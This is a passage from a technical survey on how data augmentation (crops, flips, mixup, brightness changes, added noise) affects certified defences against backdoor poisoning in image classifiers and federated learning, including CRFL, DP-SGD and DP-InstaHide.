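The malicious update and the clean images cancel as before only if the defended and undefended runs also make the same random choices for the clean images. The convexity bound from the linear case then still holds. Because it is linear in $a$, the expected rise in backdoor loss is at least $p \cdot \mathbb E[a] - \mathbb E[a_y]$. FLIP's own lower bound contains a minimum over classes, which must be taken for each random choice before averaging, because the minimum of the averages can be too high to be a valid lower bound.

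Augmentation can weaken the defence if the client stamps the trigger onto its images before augmenting them. In the four-pixel example, mirroring moves the trigger from the last pixel to the first, where it does not overlap the trigger used at test time. If the client mirrors half its images, the trigger's own contribution to the inner product $x \cdot z_jA$ halves on average.

Crops have a larger effect. A common augmentation for CIFAR-10 pads the image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a random window of the original size, which gives 81 possible positions. A solid white patch of four by four pixels then overlaps its original position by only 20% on average. If the image is also mirrored at random, the average overlap for a patch in a corner falls to about 10%. The shifts may affect a convolutional network less, because it applies the same filters at every position. A client can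 avoid the loss of overlap by augmenting the image before stamping the patch on it.

CRFL's bound for a linear model depends on the length of the trigger. Mirroring an image doesn't change that length, and cropping with zero padding can only shorten it, so the certificate still holds if both runs use the same random choices. If the padding instead mirrors the image's border, a single crop can contain up to four copies of a trigger pixel near a corner. This can double the trigger's length, which halves the size of the original trigger that the certificate covers.

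### Mixup and colour changes

Mixup blends two images and their labels with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If the first image carries a trigger, the blend is

$$\lambda(x_1+\delta) + (1-\lambda)x_2 = \big(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2\big) + \lambda\delta ,$$

with label $\lambda q_1 + (1-\lambda)q_2$. The trigger becomes fainter and the label softer. The gradient formula for a linear layer accepts soft labels, so the proof still works. If both images carry the same additive trigger, it keeps its full strength.

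Mixing images makes a trigger fainter but doesn't necessarily strengthen the certificate. CRFL's bound depends on the poisoned share of the batch times the trigger's length. If each image enters two equal mixtures, the trigger is half as long, but up to twice as many training examples contain it, so the product can stay the same.

Multiplying every pixel by a brightness factor is also linear, but software then clips the result to the permitted range. Suppose a trigger adds 0.3 to a pixel and the client brightens the image by a factor of 1.5. A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.3 without the trigger and 0.75 with it, a shift of 0.45. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.9 without the trigger and 1.35 with it, which clips to 1, so the shift is only 0.1. Because the shift now depends on the pixel's original value, a single vector can no longer describe the trigger.

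Clipping never increases the difference between two values. Brightening an image by a factor of 1.5 therefore increases a trigger's length by at most that factor, and this limit still works in a proof that depends only on the trigger's length.

Gamma correction, which raises each pixel to a power, can magnify a trigger much more. With a power of one half, a trigger that changes a black pixel from 0 to 0.01 changes the corrected pixel from 0 to 0.1, ten times as much. A proof would have to allow for this magnification on dark images.

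### Guarantees that count whole clients

A certificate that limits each client's influence is the easiest case for deep networks, because augmentation happens before the client sends its update. If the server clips that update and adds noise for user-level privacy, the client's largest possible contribution is the same whether it trained on one version of each image or a thousand.

Voting also works as before, as long as the random crops come from fixed seeds that no malicious client can affect. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the voting models train on images with added Gaussian noise, but the training procedure is deterministic.

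These certificates would fail if clients shared information to augment their data. If they exchanged blended images, for example, a malicious client's pixels could affect honest clients' updates, or models in other voting groups. The same problem would arise if the clients jointly learned which augmentations to use.

A malicious client can train on triggered images without augmenting them, even if the other clients crop and mix their images. A client-level certificate already covers this case, but an experiment that augments poisoned and clean images in the same way doesn't test it.

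### Guarantees that count training examples

A certificate against a few poisoned examples has to account for every way one example can influence training. Suppose DP-SGD clips gradients to length $C$. If it makes 16 augmented copies of an image and clips each copy's gradient separately, adding that image can change the sum of the gradients by up to $16C$ instead of $C$. The noise would then have to be 16 times larger to give the same protection.

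De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, avoid this by averaging the gradients of the copies before clipping:

$$\mathrm{clip}_C\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{ij}\Big),$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient on copy $j$ of image $i$. However many copies there are, the image contributes one vector of length at most $C$.

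The averaging also improves accuracy. When De and colleagues used one random crop or flip per image, as in ordinary training, accuracy fell, which they attribute to the extra variation in the gradients. With 16 averaged copies, the validation accuracy of a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.2% to 78.4% at the same privacy level of $\epsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

That privacy level is far too weak for a useful backdoor certificate. Under the prediction theorem of Xie and colleagues, it covers at most one changed example, even if every trained model agrees on the answer. At $\epsilon = 1$, the theorem covers up to six changed examples, but De and colleagues' best accuracy at that level without pretraining was 56.8%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised it to 94.7%, which suggests that pretraining improves accuracy more than augmentation does when the noise is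 heavy.

Many practitioners avoid combining augmentation with DP-SGD. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found only two studies that combined them, both using basic geometric changes. Most of the others avoided augmentation or didn't mention it. The review gives the same explanation, that augmentation makes noisy training less stable, and calls for controlled experiments.

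Mixing different images also violates the assumption in DP-SGD's analysis that each clipped gradient depends on only one example. A poisoned image that enters two mixtures changes two clipped gradients, each by up to $2C$. The total change can reach $4C$, four times the maximum from adding or removing an unmixed image. Mixing several augmented copies of the same image avoids this problem because the result still depends on one example.

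### Can random augmentation strengthen a guarantee?

Random cropping sometimes removes the part of an image that an attacker has altered. Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use this to prove a privacy theorem in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*. They compare two datasets that differ only inside one rectangle of one image, where the rectangle might contain a licence plate, for example. If the crop misses the rectangle, that training step is the same for both datasets. The chance that the rectangle influences a step is therefore the chance of selecting the image times the chance that the crop touches the rectangle.

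In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a random crop of 250 by 250 touches a central rectangle of 50 by 50 about 16% of the time, and a rectangle of the same size in the corner about 0.4% of the time. If training selects each image with probability 1% per step, each step has about a 0.16% chance of using any part of the central rectangle. Durmaz and colleagues found that the stronger analysis improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy on street-scene datasets, where a network labels every pixel.

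This is a privacy result, but the same accounting could in principle certify against an attacker who pastes small triggers into existing images. It would give no guarantee under the CIFAR-10 recipe above, because every crop contains the centre of the image. It would also give none for a classifier if the attacker changes the image's label, because the wrong label affects training whichever part the crop shows. As with sample-level privacy in general, the guarantee depends on clients following the procedure, and a malicious client can skip the cropping.

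Noise on the training images can also help. An appendix to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* considers an attacker who shifts some training images slightly. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to all the images and then trains on them with DP-SGD. If the shifts have combined length $r$, the noise on the images makes the clean and altered versions indistinguishable part of the time. For $\epsilon \ge 0$, the privacy profile then shrinks by the factor

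$$w = 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{r}{2s}\Big) - 1 .$$

When $r = s$, the factor is 0.38. For a white two-by-two patch on a black background and noise of 0.2, the factor is almost 1, so the noise helps only against faint changes.

The theorem as printed needs two qualifications. First, it applies the same factor when $\epsilon$ is negative, which can't be right because even two identical training runs then have a profile of $1 - e^{\epsilon}$. The correct bound for negative $\epsilon$ adds $(1-w)(1-e^{\epsilon})$. This affects the certificates because they search over negative values too. Second, the length $r$ must cover all the altered images together. Ten images that each move by 0.1 have a combined shift of 0.32, but a reader could take the theorem's wording to mean that $r$ is 0.1.

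### DP-InstaHide

The most direct attempt to get a guarantee from augmentation is *DP-InstaHide* (2021), in which Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues started from experiments on backdoors in centralised training. They pasted a small random patch onto training images of one CIFAR-10 class, without changing the labels, and measured how often a ResNet-18 assigned patched test images from another class to that class. Besides mixup, they tried CutMix, which pastes a random rectangle of one image onto another and weights the labels by area.

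| Training | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Mixup fails as a defense when every image in the target class carries the patch. Every mixture with a share of the target label then also contains a faint patch, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix often covers the patch or leaves it out, which forces the model to learn what the class itself looks like.

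An attacker who knows about the augmentation can succeed much more often. A different kind of attack slightly alters 1% of the training images so that one chosen test image gets the wrong label. Augmenting the data with mixtures of four images held this attack's success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker took the mixing into account.

For a guarantee, Borgnia and colleagues add noise. The method averages $k$ images drawn at random from a dataset of $n$, adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale $\sigma$ to every pixel, and repeats this $T$ times to produce the training set. They proved that the result is differentially private with

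$$\epsilon = T \ln\!\Big(1 - \frac kn + \frac kn\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

and $\delta = 0$. Any network trained on these images inherits the guarantee, because training uses nothing else from the original data. The same loss theorem as for private training then gives a floor under the attack's loss.

The values of $\epsilon$ are far too large to be useful. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, 50,000 mixtures of four images each, and noise of 16/255 (one of the tested strengths), $\epsilon$ is about 211. The lower bound for a single poisoned image is then $e^{-211}$ times the clean loss. If training drew fresh mixtures on each of 40 passes, $\epsilon$ would be about 8,400.

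Even these figures rely on an assumption that ordinary images violate. The theorem requires that the absolute pixel differences between any two images sum to at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a black image and a white one differ by a total of 3,072. Scaling the images down to meet the condition would require scaling the noise down by the same factor, because otherwise the noise would overwhelm the images.

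Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than adding noise alone. But they compare the privacy loss from releasing one mixture with the loss from releasing a whole noisy dataset. For a full training set of mixtures, the theorem shows no improvement. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the formula never gives an $\epsilon$ below $T/(n\sigma)$. With as many mixtures as images, this bound is $1/\sigma$, exactly the $\epsilon$ for adding noise once to each image without mixing. At the noise level above, adding noise without mixing gives $\epsilon \approx 16$, compared with 211 for mixtures of four.

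The method may still be a good practical defence. Noise of 16/255 combined with MaxUp, which generates several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, stopped the informed attacker completely. But the theorem doesn't cover MaxUp, so the evidence is only experimental. The comparison with DP-SGD, against which the attack succeeded 86.25% of the time in one test, is also weak. The version of DP-SGD tested clipped the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's, so it lacked the usual privacy guarantee.

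In federated learning, an honest client could use DP-InstaHide to limit the effect of bad examples in its own data, but a malicious client would send an update trained on unmixed, noiseless images.

### Intervals around augmented images

The interval method of Sosnin and colleagues fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a client could fix the random augmentations in the same way. Mirroring then only reorders the pixel intervals, a brightness change scales them, and clipping pixel values can be handled by clipping both ends of each interval. With mixup, the client has to treat every mixture that contains a poisoned image as altered, so an attacker who controls $n$ images may affect several times that many training examples.

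The certificate then applies only to that sequence of crops, flips and mixtures. To cover every possible sequence, the intervals must enclose all versions of each image. Image A in the four-pixel example has pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, and its mirror image has 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The intervals for the two middle pixels become [0.4, 0.6] even without an attack. Their width of 0.2 is about 11 times that of the test-time change that reduced certified accuracy on retinal scans to below 50%. Random crops would widen the intervals further, particularly at the edges of objects, where neighbouring pixels differ most.
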